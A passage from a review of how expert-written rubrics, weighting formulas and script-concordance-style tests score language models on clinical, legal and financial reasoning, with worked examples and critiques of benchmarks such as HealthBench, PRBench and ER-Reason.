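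Sharma and colleagues also tested two changes to the wording of criteria. They measured agreement between human graders and language models with macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights each possible verdict equally. Including a few examples in a criterion raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.04. When a language model expanded each criterion to about 100 words, agreement fell by about 0.2. The longer versions contained extra facts and conditions, so the automated graders were probably applying a different standard from the human ones. A model can help to find vague wording, but this evidence suggests that experts should check any criteria it rewrites.

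Ismail and colleagues added a check after trial grading. A clinician marked three models' responses against every criterion, and the same models then marked them too. If at least two models disagreed with the clinician on a criterion, the clinician reviewed it and made the final decision. This is a good way to catch marking mistakes, but as described it corrects the marks and not the wording of the criteria, so an ambiguous criterion could stay in the rubric. It also would not reveal that a criterion is unfair to a good response, because the clinician and the models could all agree that the response had not met it.

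### Criteria that many cases share

A criterion written for one case applies to only a few responses, so researchers rarely have enough judgements to tell whether graders interpret it the same way. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, partly solves this problem by combining two types of criteria. Physicians wrote most of its 48,562 criteria for individual conversations in its set of 5,000. Another 34 "consensus criteria", which several physicians validated, apply to many conversations and cover recurring issues such as when to send someone to emergency care or ask for more information.

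*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the physicians' marks for these shared criteria. The data consist of 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, usually two for each pairing of response and criterion. The 34 criteria have only 30 different wordings, because some apply the same text to different situations.

The reanalysis also gives some evidence about the rule that criteria should be objective. Three language models classified the wording of the criteria and, by majority vote, labelled about 70% of it normative, meaning that it called for a judgement about what a good response should do. Physicians disagreed somewhat more on criteria with more normative wording. But normative wording, criterion length and response length together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. Removing words like "appropriate" is therefore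 worthwhile but unlikely to make graders agree much more often.

All of these judgements are about the shared criteria, so we can't tell from them whether physicians would apply the tens of thousands of case-specific criteria as consistently. The case-specific criteria are often more concrete, which should help, but they have been tested much less.

### Reference reasoning from case reports

Instead of writing criteria, researchers can compare a model's reasoning with a published case report, in which doctors usually explain how they reached the diagnosis or chose the treatment. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, did this for MedR-Bench, which has 957 diagnosis cases and 496 treatment cases. *Medmarks* (2026), a large suite of medical benchmarks, now includes MedR-Bench.

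Qiu and colleagues collected case reports from after July 2024, to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. GPT-4o turned each report into a case summary, a series of reasoning steps from the discussion section, and a final diagnosis or treatment. An automated grader, also running on GPT-4o, then split each model's reasoning into steps. It discarded steps that only repeated information or were irrelevant, and searched the web to check the facts in the remaining "effective" steps. It also looked for each of the report's steps in the model's reasoning. This produced three scores:

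Efficiency = effective steps / all steps in the model's reasoning

Factuality = factually correct effective steps / all effective steps

Completeness = reference steps found in the model's reasoning / all reference steps

Suppose a model writes ten reasoning steps. Eight are effective, so it scores 80% for efficiency. Seven of those eight are correct, so it scores 88% for factuality. If its reasoning includes four of the five steps in the case report, it scores 80% for completeness.

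The study's five models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the results are mainly useful for understanding the method. Given all the test results, each model diagnosed more than 80% of cases correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 did best with 90%. Factuality was mostly above 90%, but completeness was usually between 70% and 80%. Qiu and colleagues concluded that the models often omitted critical reasoning steps.

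That conclusion depends on the case reports containing the right steps. Authors write the discussion section after they know the answer, and they may emphasise what makes the case worth publishing. A model that makes the diagnosis from different but equally good evidence scores lower on completeness. Writing more can also raise the completeness score. On the diagnosis cases with full test results, Qwen-QwQ had the lowest efficiency, at 71%, but the highest completeness of any open model, at 80%. The automated grader was also less reliable on completeness. In human checks of 100 samples for each task, it was right 98% of the time about which steps were effective and 99% about facts, but only 90% about whether a reference step was present.

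The treatment cases show the problem more clearly. Most models scored above 95% for factuality, yet no model's treatment plan counted as correct in more than 31% of cases. Some of the plans were surely poor, but many conditions have several acceptable treatments, and a case report normally describes the one the patient received. Qiu and colleagues tried to allow for this by having the grader search for information about treatments as well as consult the case report. They did not say how often the grader accepted a good plan that differed from the original.

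### When a good answer takes another route

Rubrics written from an expert's ideal answer have the same weakness. The New Hampshire rubric gives 10 points, the maximum for a criterion, for citing a particular 2011 court decision. A response that used a different precedent to establish the same right to film the police would not earn those points, even if its argument was just as strong.

The obstetric case by Ismail and colleagues is harder to judge. The patient is pregnant with twins and has severe asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Labetalol is a common treatment, but it can narrow the airways. The ideal answer treats asthma as a relative contraindication, meaning the doctor should weigh the drug's benefits against the risk. All three models simply ruled out labetalol and failed the criterion.

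Ismail and colleagues defend their criterion with a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received intravenous labetalol during their hospital stay for delivery. But more than 80% did not, although some of them may not have needed an intravenous drug. The models did omit the weighing of risks that the clinician wanted to see, but a doctor who avoided labetalol in severe asthma and chose another drug might be making a good decision.

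On this case the models scored between 7% and 12%, and all of them failed the same 33 of the 38 highest-weighted criteria. Ismail and colleagues describe such failures as shared blind spots. The failures could also arise because many of the criteria follow from a few choices in one clinician's answer, so a response that makes different choices fails all of those criteria.

The way researchers select cases can make this problem worse. Ismail and colleagues kept a case only if the three models averaged below 60% on its rubric, and PRBench's "Hard" subset is the half of the tasks with the lowest average scores. Models do badly both on difficult cases and on cases with unfair rubrics, so selecting for low scores favours both kinds.

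One of several remedies rubric writers have tried is to accept alternatives within a criterion. One criterion in the finance rubric, for example, requires at least two of six tactics for timing payments. This is fairer than requiring one particular tactic, but a response with two good tactics that aren't on the list still fails. Sharma and colleagues tell their automated grader that the examples in a criterion are correct but not exhaustive, and that it should use its own judgement about others. That leaves room for unexpected answers, but it makes the criterion less objective and requires a grader with knowledge of the subject.

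Sharma and colleagues also separate mandatory criteria, which any adequate response must meet, from optional ones. This helps if the experts reserve the mandatory label for what every good answer needs. In the obstetric case, "explains how the asthma affects the choice of blood pressure drug" could be mandatory, while a preference for labetalol could be optional. They also avoid a single reference essay, so that a response does not have to follow one author's structure.

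A group of experts is less likely than a single expert to mistake a personal habit for a requirement. Ten experts together agreed on the reference reasoning for MedThink-Bench, the set of 500 questions in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*. A group may still settle on one line of reasoning and leave out others that its members would have accepted.

A more direct test would be to have other specialists answer the case without seeing the rubric, then grade their answers with it. Neither Akyürek and colleagues nor Ismail and colleagues report doing this. If several good obstetricians also failed most of those 33 criteria, the clinicians would need to rewrite the rubric before drawing conclusions about the models.

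## How weighted criteria become a score

Once a grader has marked each criterion as met or not met, a formula turns the marks into a score. Different formulas can give the same response very different scores. For example, a response that omits an urgent scan can score 0.50 under one published rule and 0 under another.

### The standard formula

HealthBench and PRBench calculate the score for a case in the same way:

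score = (weights of positive criteria met − penalties for negative criteria met) / sum of all positive weights

The model's overall score is the average of its scores on all cases, so a case with ten criteria counts as much as one with thirty. An average below 0 becomes 0, and one above 1 becomes 1.

For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues asked experts to choose one of six importance levels before choosing an exact weight, so that the weights would be more consistent.

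| Weight | Level | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +8 to +10 | Critically important | The response fails to answer the question without it |
| +4 to +7 | Important | Adds real depth or accuracy, but an acceptable response could lack it |
| +1 to +3 | Slightly important | Nice to have |
| −1 to −3 | Slightly detrimental | A minor problem or irrelevant tangent |
| −4 to −7 | Detrimental | A significant error in a response that is still broadly valid |
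| −8 to −10 | Critically detrimental | Makes the response invalid, harmful or unethical |

Take the woman with a suspected clot in her lungs again, and suppose her blood pressure is normal. An invented rubric for her case might have these five criteria:

- +10: recommends an urgent chest scan
- +5: cites the swollen calf as evidence for a clot
- +3: explains why pneumonia is less likely
- +2: mentions the recent knee replacement
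- −8: recommends a clot-dissolving drug immediately, which risks serious bleeding so soon after surgery

The positive weights add up to 20. The last column of the next table shows PRBench's alternative "min-normalised" score.

| Response | Points | Standard score | Positive criteria met | Min-normalised score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends the scan and nothing else | 10 | 0.50 | 1 of 4 | 0.64 |
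| Meets every positive criterion except the scan | 10 | 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 0.64 |
| Recommends the scan and the clot-dissolving drug | 2 | 0.10 | 1 of 4 | 0.36 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0.29 |

Without weights, the response that omits the scan would score three times as much as the one that recommends it. The weights in the clot rubric only make the two scores equal, although most doctors would surely prefer the response that recommends the scan. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria for each case, counts all criteria equally and acknowledges that this ignores how serious an error is.

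Min-normalised scoring sets the worst possible response to 0 and the best to 1. If P is the sum of the positive weights and N is the total size of the penalties, the score is (points + N) / (P + N). Akyürek and colleagues use it to compare categories of criteria, such as legal accuracy. In some cases every criterion in a category is negative, so the standard formula would divide by zero. Min-normalised scores also stay the same when an expert rewrites "recommends the drug, −8" as "avoids recommending the drug, +8". The drawback is that a blank response scores 0.29 for not recommending the drug.

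A single case can also have a negative score. A response that only recommended the drug would get −8/20, or −0.40. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that HealthBench keeps such negative scores and clips only the average. If the same model scored 0.60 on another case, its average would be 0.10. Raising the negative score to 0 first would lift the average to 0.30. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, has no floor at all, because a floor would hide the mistakes that negative criteria are meant to catch.

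Some rubrics score an error lower than an omission on every criterion. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), most criteria give full points if met, half if partly met and none if omitted, and subtract half for an error. One response met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored 36%. If the three omissions had been errors, it would have scored 14%.

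### Caps for dangerous omissions

PRBench defines a critical criterion as one that a response must meet to avoid failing, but a response that misses one can still score high under its formula. The longer the rubric, the less the omission lowers the score. Suppose a rubric has 18 criteria, about the PRBench average, with one worth +10 and the other 17 worth +5 each. A response that misses only the critical one would score 85/95, or 0.89. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) recommends this calculation as a check on any set of weights.

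Small differences between weights hardly matter, though larger ones help. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) gave safety and numerical accuracy 1.25 times the weight of other qualities. The gap between the two systems it compared was 0.103 with these weights and almost the same, 0.109, with equal weights.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that no set of positive weights solves the problem completely. Let w be the critical quality's share of the total weight. A system that scores 0 on the critical quality but is perfect on everything else gets 1 − w overall. It beats a system that scores b on every quality, and so b overall, whenever b is less than 1 − w. In the clot rubric, w is 0.5. A model that never recommended the scan but met every other positive criterion would score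 0.50. It would beat a model that met all four in 40% of cases and none in the rest, which would score 0.40. The paper concludes that an average may be used to rank systems that have already met a safety requirement, but should not be used to decide whether they meet it.

Jiang and colleagues propose "non-compensable" caps for this reason. If missing the scan capped the score at 0.30, the response with the three lesser points would fall from 0.50 to 0.30, and the scan-only response would stay at 0.50.

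Several benchmarks use a stricter version that sets the score to zero. *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice unstated problems in professional work, gives a zero to any response that fails a mandatory criterion. A response that passes them all starts at 0.40 and can earn up to 0.60 more from the other criteria. The argument is that expertise is "conjunctive", so a financial model with the wrong discount rate is worthless however well written the report is.

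*GAPS* (2025), a medical benchmark, and Med Evidence Bench, which Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, give zero for a critical error instead. The results for the clot rubric differ considerably:

| Rule | Scan only | Everything but the scan | Scan and clot-dissolving drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard formula | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
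| Cap of 0.30 for missing the scan | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Zero for missing the scan, as in *KWBench* | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Zero for recommending the drug, as in *GAPS* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A rubric for high-stakes cases probably needs rules for both errors and omissions. A rule about errors misses the failure to order a necessary scan, and a rule about omissions misses a dangerous prescription unless the rubric also makes avoiding that drug mandatory. *AI Consilium* (2026) has a more selective rule for invented clinical facts. A response that contains one gets 0 for factual accuracy and at most 1 point on each criterion that relied on the invention, such as the differential diagnosis, so it can't make up the lost points by being well organised.

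Examiners of human clinicians have similar rules. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a Nigerian test for health workers learning to insert a contraceptive device. To pass, they had to perform every critical step correctly and score at least 80% on the others. In *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, a step counted as essential only if all the judges agreed that performing it poorly would put a patient at risk.

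The main argument against caps is that they make scores less reliable. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that exams tend to be more reliable when good results can offset bad ones than when candidates must pass every part. Suppose a case has five mandatory criteria and a grader judges each correctly 95% of the time. If the grader's mistakes are independent, a response that meets all five has only a 77% chance of passing (0.95⁵). A cap also makes a questionable criterion much more damaging. If the labetalol criterion in the obstetric case were mandatory, a doctor who sensibly chose a different drug would get zero. One compromise is to report critical failures alongside an uncapped score, as the health-checkup study does.

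### Results for critical criteria

Jiang and colleagues say the strongest evidence for caps comes from the five medical cases by Ismail and colleagues. The criteria for these cases have weights from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), with no penalties. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.47, GPT 5.4 0.38 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.37. Newer models have since replaced all three.

| Weight | Number of criteria | Share met, from worst to best model |
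| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80.0–90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3–45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8–38.1% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32.4–41.7% |

All the models failed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria. In one case, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a diuretic and a blood pressure drug were together causing a patient's kidneys to fail. As a result, the kidneys were too slow to clear salicylate, the substance poisoning the patient. No model made both connections.

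Ismail and colleagues call the overall pattern an "inversion of clinical priority", which is a bit too strong because models did no better on criteria with weights of 3 and 4 than on the critical ones. The contrast is between ten trivial criteria and nearly everything else. Many of the trivial criteria were probably about presentation, since all three models met every style criterion and seven of the eight about following instructions. The results fit a simpler description, in which the models produced well-formatted responses but left out much of the important clinical content.

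Of the 55 criteria that every model missed, 33 come from the disputable obstetric rubric. In the other four cases, every model missed the same 22 of 70 critical criteria, or 31%. That is still a large share, but the researchers selected cases for low scores, so we can infer little from it about ordinary cases.

Weighting changed the models' scores little. With all 184 criteria pooled, the models met 33%, 36% and 45% of them, and earned 31%, 34% and 43% of the weighted points. The scores were close because 59% of the criteria had the maximum weight. These results give little support to what Jiang and colleagues also conclude from the study, that evaluations without weights miss dangerous omissions. The breakdown by weight was much more informative than the weighted total.

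### Covering a point and getting it right

A response can also address every topic on a checklist and be wrong about most of them. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage and correctness separately on 11 tasks from nine fields, including law, medicine and finance. Each task has a checklist, designed or validated by experts, of what a response should contain, such as the remedy sought in a lawsuit. For each item, a language model extracts the relevant information from the response and from a human-written reference text. A second model then checks whether either extract contains all the information in the other.

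Coverage = items the response says anything about / all items

Precision = items where the reference contains everything the response says / all items

Recall = items where the response contains everything the reference says / all items

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A response that addresses eight of the ten items on a checklist has 80% coverage, but if its precision is 30% and its recall is 20%, its F1 is only 24%.

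The 11 models in the 2025 version of *ExpertLongBench* covered over 67% of items, but the best average F1 was 26.8 out of 100. Coverage was only weakly related to F1, and for summaries of companies' environmental and social reports, responses with higher coverage tended to have lower F1. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models for the conference version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1, at 33.4.

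A response loses precision on an item if it adds a true detail that the reference lacks, and loses recall if it leaves out one of several details, so an F1 of 33.4 does not mean that two-thirds of the content was false. This scoring especially penalizes long documents. No model in the 2025 version reached an F1 of 8 on drafting statements of fact for legal cases, where the reference texts average more than 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words).

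Nobody appears to have published *ExpertLongBench* scores for newer models, but other benchmarks give some idea of what has changed. In *AnalystBench*, Pham, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 scored above 90% on quality checklists for executive summaries but did much worse when it had to synthesise very large amounts of source material. On Med Evidence Bench, ten recent systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, interpreted real laboratory reports. They averaged 77% of the points for identifying relevant information, but only 16% for recommending the next steps the physicians wanted. Zhao and colleagues did not test doctors on these cases, so it's unclear how many of those recommendations a good doctor would have made.

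Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting completeness and correctness as separate scores. A hospital could then tell whether a model leaves things out or gets them wrong, and the two problems call for different precautions.

### Why longer responses score higher

The standard formula favours long responses because most criteria reward the presence of something. A response that lists every test a doctor could order will include the right one, and it loses no points for the unnecessary tests unless the rubric penalises them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, among 4,000 responses, longer ones met more of the criteria requiring something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with meeting criteria requiring something to be absent.

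Some automated graders also favor longer responses. When *Judging the Judges* (2026) added filler to responses, three of the models it tested favored the padded versions, while Claude slightly favored the originals. A detailed rubric may reduce this bias. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher with all six graders. But writers whose answers averaged about 230 characters scored about the same as those whose answers averaged about 520 (0.875 and 0.868). Length seems to have helped only when the extra text covered more of the rubric.

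A length correction subtracts points from responses that are longer than some reference length and adds points to shorter ones:

adjusted score = score − β × (length − reference length)

To estimate β, Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed responses to the same cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median length rose from about 500 characters to 1,900. On average across both models, scores rose by 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters. The reference length for the laboratory cases was the median response length, 1,730 characters. A score of 0.50 would therefore drop to 0.44 for a response of 2,730 characters and rise to 0.56 for one of 730. A response with a safety-critical error still scores zero, however short it is.

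The correction left the ranking of the ten systems on the laboratory cases unchanged. On simpler cases with an explicit question, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456. Rankings are most likely to change when scores are close. A similar adjustment reversed the order of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional, according to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026).

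It is hard to say which ranking is right. Asking for more detail produces useful content as well as padding. β includes both, so the correction removes some points that a response earned for substance. Zhao and colleagues also applied a β estimated from two models to all ten, and they treat the adjusted scores only as a check on the main results.

Akyürek and colleagues instead plot scores against length and let the reader judge the trade-off. On PRBench's finance tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with much shorter responses. Rubrics can also penalise padding directly. One PRBench criterion deducts points for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code, and *GAPS* deducts a little for redundant or off-topic passages. These penalties don't affect a long response that is relevant throughout, but they depend on someone recognising what is irrelevant.

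## Tests of how a judgement changes as evidence arrives

The rubrics described so far score a finished response. Much of a doctor's reasoning happens earlier, when a scan or blood test comes back and makes one diagnosis more likely and another less. Medical schools have tested this step for more than two decades with the script concordance test, which researchers have also given to language models. Other researchers have built longer tests, in which a model works through a case in stages or must request test results and other findings.

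### A scoring key made of votes

The script concordance test takes its name from script theory, which holds that clinicians store their knowledge as "scripts", networks that link an illness to its usual features and treatment. For each question, the examinee reads a hypothesis and a new finding, then rates how much more or less likely the finding makes the hypothesis. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 63-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department with weakness on her left side. The examinee is thinking of a brain abscess and then learns that the patient had dental work a month ago. The answers range from −2 (the abscess is ruled out or almost ruled out) through 0 (neither more nor less likely) to +2 (certain or almost certain).

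No answer is correct in advance. The test's makers recruit a reference panel of experienced clinicians, who take the test separately, and the spread of their answers becomes the scoring key. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, give the usual formula:

credit for an answer = experts who chose it / experts who chose the most popular answer

Suppose ten experts answer the abscess question. Six choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2.

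| Answer | Experts who chose it | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| +1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| +2 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

An examinee's score is the average credit over all the questions, as a percentage. Twenty cases with three questions each take about an hour.

Some disagreement among the expert panel is useful in these tests, unlike in a multiple-choice exam, where a question that divides the experts is a bad one. Questions on which the panel varies a little are better at separating experienced examinees from inexperienced ones. Fournier and colleagues advise dropping questions on which the panel varies a lot, since those mostly add noise. They recommend at least 15 experts for an important exam and warn that panels of fewer than ten give less dependable results.

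Even the experts who supplied the key would not score 100%. In the example, their average credit is (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.17) / 10, or 0.77. Charlin, Gagnon and colleagues point out in *Assessment in the Context of Uncertainty Using the Script Concordance Test* that a raw score can be interpreted only alongside the panel's mean and spread. A model that scores 68% may therefore be closer to the experts than it appears.

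### Would an examinee do well by always answering 0?

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) make the best-known criticism of the scoring in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*. They argue, first, that partial credit makes the key logically inconsistent. In an invented example, five experts choose +1 (the finding supports the hypothesis), four choose −1 (it counts against the hypothesis) and one chooses 0 (it makes no difference). An examinee who chooses −1 earns 0.8, and one who chooses 0 earns 0.2. Two opposite conclusions therefore both get high marks, while the answer between them gets very little. A test-maker who followed the advice of Fournier and colleagues would probably discard that question, but questions with a milder form of the problem could remain in the test.

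Their second objection is that published studies mostly assessed reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the questions in a test rank the examinees. Alpha does not show whether a second panel would have produced the same key, or whether an examinee would score the same a month later.

The third objection, which has caused the most argument, is that answers at the ends of the scale score lower on average than answers near the middle, so cautious examinees score higher whether or not their caution is justified. Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed one set of results and found that examinees could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2, and that someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the actual examinees. They concluded that nobody should recommend this way of scoring.

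Lubarsky and colleagues, who include long-standing users of the test, replied that the reanalysis rested on a single exam with a panel of only eight. They repeated the calculation on three exams with larger panels:

| Exam | Experts on the panel | Average score of real examinees | Always answering 0 | Answering at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiation oncology | 42 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
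| Neurology | 16 | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| General surgery | 21 | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

With these panels, always answering 0 no longer beats the average examinee, but it still scores over 50%. In radiation oncology, it matches the medical students' average of 51.6. Lubarsky and colleagues accept that this is a serious threat to the test's validity.

They also tried removing questions whose most popular answer was 0. In the radiation oncology exam, the trick would fall short of a pass mark two standard deviations below the mean once such questions made up less than about 7% of the test. But the exam would then hardly test whether a doctor can recognise an irrelevant finding. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* attributes another proposal, a three-point scale, to Lineberry and colleagues. However, Lubarsky and colleagues found that random answers scored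 higher on a three-point scale, between 44% and 54%.

In practice, students, residents and panel members used the five points of the scale in similar proportions, and nobody seemed to be using the 0 trick. Scores also tend to rise with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, fourth-year students averaged 68.9 and third-year students 64.0. If everyone uses the scale in much the same way, differences in answering style cannot explain much of that gap. Teachers still use the voting key, most recently in *Pain Management in Older Adults*, where 13 geriatricians supplied the votes.

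### Language models take the test

It is much less safe to assume that language models use the scale in a similar way. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025) assembled 750 questions from ten exam sets, nine of them previously unreleased, and compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The journal *NEJM AI* published an expanded version with ten models later that year.

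*Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, PcMED Project's summary of the journal article, reports that OpenAI's o3 did best, with 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models that reason at length before answering matched or beat students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

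Although o1-preview received 78 perfect R-IDEA scores out of 80, it did worse on the script concordance test than GPT-4o, which does not have the same training in step-by-step reasoning.

McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to overconfidence. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, in Jiang and colleagues' summary, and both habits lower a score under the voting key. The objection about response style was largely hypothetical for human examinees, but it matters for models because part of their deficit could come from how they use the scale rather than how they weigh evidence.

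The scale's labels may partly explain this. In the brain abscess example, +2 means "certain or almost certain", while Fournier and colleagues suggest "very likely". A model that picks +2 may be overconfident, or it may be applying the label more loosely than the panel did. Scoring only the direction of each shift would help to distinguish the two.

The shortage of 0s is harder to explain by how models interpret the labels, because a model that says an irrelevant finding makes a diagnosis more likely is wrong under any interpretation. Unfortunately, the remedy for examinees who always answer 0 would remove many of the questions that reveal this mistake.

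Always answering 0 scored about 52% on the three exams that Lubarsky and colleagues studied, roughly what Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored on McCoy's questions. The questions differ, so Gemini may have done better than always answering 0 would have on McCoy's. Still, the comparison suggests that anyone who publishes a model's score should publish the always-0 score beside it. The ten models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

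### Several updates for one patient

Each script concordance question stands alone, but a doctor's second judgement about a patient builds on the first. In *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) aimed for a test closer to how doctors work. Emergency physicians wrote 194 cases from real patient records, each with three to five possible diagnoses. The model receives findings one step at a time. At each step, it rates how its judgement has shifted, from −2 to +2, and ranks the diagnoses again. The test has 787 such questions.

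Two emergency physicians answered every question independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The project collected 2,555 physician annotations. The two physicians gave exactly the same shift only 52.6% of the time.

Because of the third physician's rulings, each question has one reference answer instead of a spread of votes. To avoid treating every deviation alike, Mehandru and colleagues use a weighted form of kappa:

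κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts in proportion to its size. If the physicians said +2, an answer of +1 counts as a quarter of a full disagreement, and an answer of −2 counts as a full one. The eight models scored between 0.54, for Microsoft's small Phi-4, and 0.69, for OpenAI's o4-mini.

Mehandru and colleagues say a model should agree with physicians at least as well as physicians agree with each other. Their figures for individual shifts don't show whether any model does, because they report exact agreement for the physicians and weighted kappa for the models. For the final ranking of diagnoses, they report rank correlations for both. The two physicians' rankings correlated at 0.77, while the models' rankings correlated with the physicians' consensus at 0.44 to 0.63, so the models probably fell short of this standard.

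Updating may not have been the models' main problem. GPT-5.2 Thinking ranked the right diagnosis first in 70% of cases when the evidence came in steps, but picked the right one in 62% when it received all the evidence at once. Seven of the eight models showed the same pattern. If step-by-step updating were the hardest part of the task, the opposite pattern would be more likely.

Mehandru and colleagues put more weight on a different comparison, in which GPT-5.2 Thinking's accuracy rose to 88% when they gave it the physicians' explanations for each shift. They suggest that the models had the medical knowledge but struggled to organise it. However, some explanations nearly reveal the answer, such as one that calls a pulmonary embolism "the least likely diagnosis". Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may have helped partly by pointing to what mattered.

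The models also differed greatly in how readily they changed their judgements. On the same cases, Claude 4.5 Thinking made 737 nonzero shifts and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 318, so models do not all overreact to new findings to the same degree. Reasoning at length did not help. GPT-5.2 did about as well with its reasoning mode off, and Claude's rankings were slightly better with it off.

Fournier and colleagues advised in 2008 against linking questions by carrying one developing case through them, because an early mistake can cause later ones and the test then counts the same weakness several times. Mehandru and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall as a case went on, but they see this as a reason to link the questions, because errors carry over in hospitals too. A designer has to choose between measuring each update without the effect of earlier mistakes and measuring how updates accumulate.

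An experiment can separate the effect of an earlier judgement from the effect of the evidence. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave language models intensive-care records and asked for the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the current findings fixed and changed only the earlier risk estimate they supplied. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the models' new estimate by 26 percentage points.

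A real earlier estimate can reasonably influence a prediction because it summarises earlier evidence, but these numbers were arbitrary. Even seeing its own previous estimate made the model's prediction worse in 46% of cases and better in 30%. The main model, Qwen3-8B, was very weak at the task to begin with. Given one patient who went on to need a ventilator and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the first only 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All eight models in the study were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in stronger ones.

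### Pairs of cases with different answers

Another way to test whether a model responds to evidence is to change the evidence and see whether the diagnosis changes. The diagnosis for the Spanish ex-smoker, for example, should change if the case is edited to say he has had finger clubbing for twenty years.

*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) contains 217 pairs of this kind about mothers, babies and children. A team of three clinicians first wrote a case in the patient's or parent's own words. They then changed as few facts as they could, sometimes one and sometimes several, to make a different diagnosis correct. They could replace a symptom, make it more severe, alter a risk factor or the timing, or add a second illness. The model sees each version separately and is not told that they are related.

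A pair counts as fully correct only if the model gets both versions right. Adewuyi and colleagues also calculate a "bias trap rate":

bias trap rate = pairs with only the first version right / all pairs with the first version right

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 82.0% of the first versions right but got both versions right in only 60.8% of the pairs. Its bias trap rate, the share of second versions it failed after solving the first, was 25.8%. GPT-5.4's rate was 25.6%. GLM-5, the worst of the models, failed half of the second versions after solving the first.

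Adewuyi and colleagues describe the underlying fault as "diagnostic fixation", in which a model sticks to its first diagnosis after the facts have changed. But the bias trap rate counts every wrong answer to the second version, not just a repeat of the first diagnosis. The counts for GPT-4o, which worked with a system for looking up reference texts, show why this matters:

| | Second version right | Second version wrong | Share of second versions wrong |
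| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First version right | 107 | 60 | 36% |
| First version wrong | 32 | 18 | 36% |

GPT-4o failed the second version equally often whether or not it had solved the first. Its bias trap rate of 36% is therefore just its overall error rate on the second versions, which it answered correctly less often than the first versions (64% against 77%). Fixation may still explain some of those errors, but a grader would have to count the wrong answers that repeat the first diagnosis to find out how many.

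Because both versions must be right for a pair to count, a low score on pairs can also reflect a model that ran out of tokens before answering, as well as one that ignored a changed fact. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026), a later study, tested a model trained for this field. The model reasoned for up to 3,000 tokens, failed to give a usable answer in 94 of 434 cases, and got 45% of pairs right. When the researchers prompted it to finish those 94 answers, it got 64% of pairs right. In most of the failures, the unfinished reasoning already included the diagnosis that the model went on to give.

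### Accuracy at each stage

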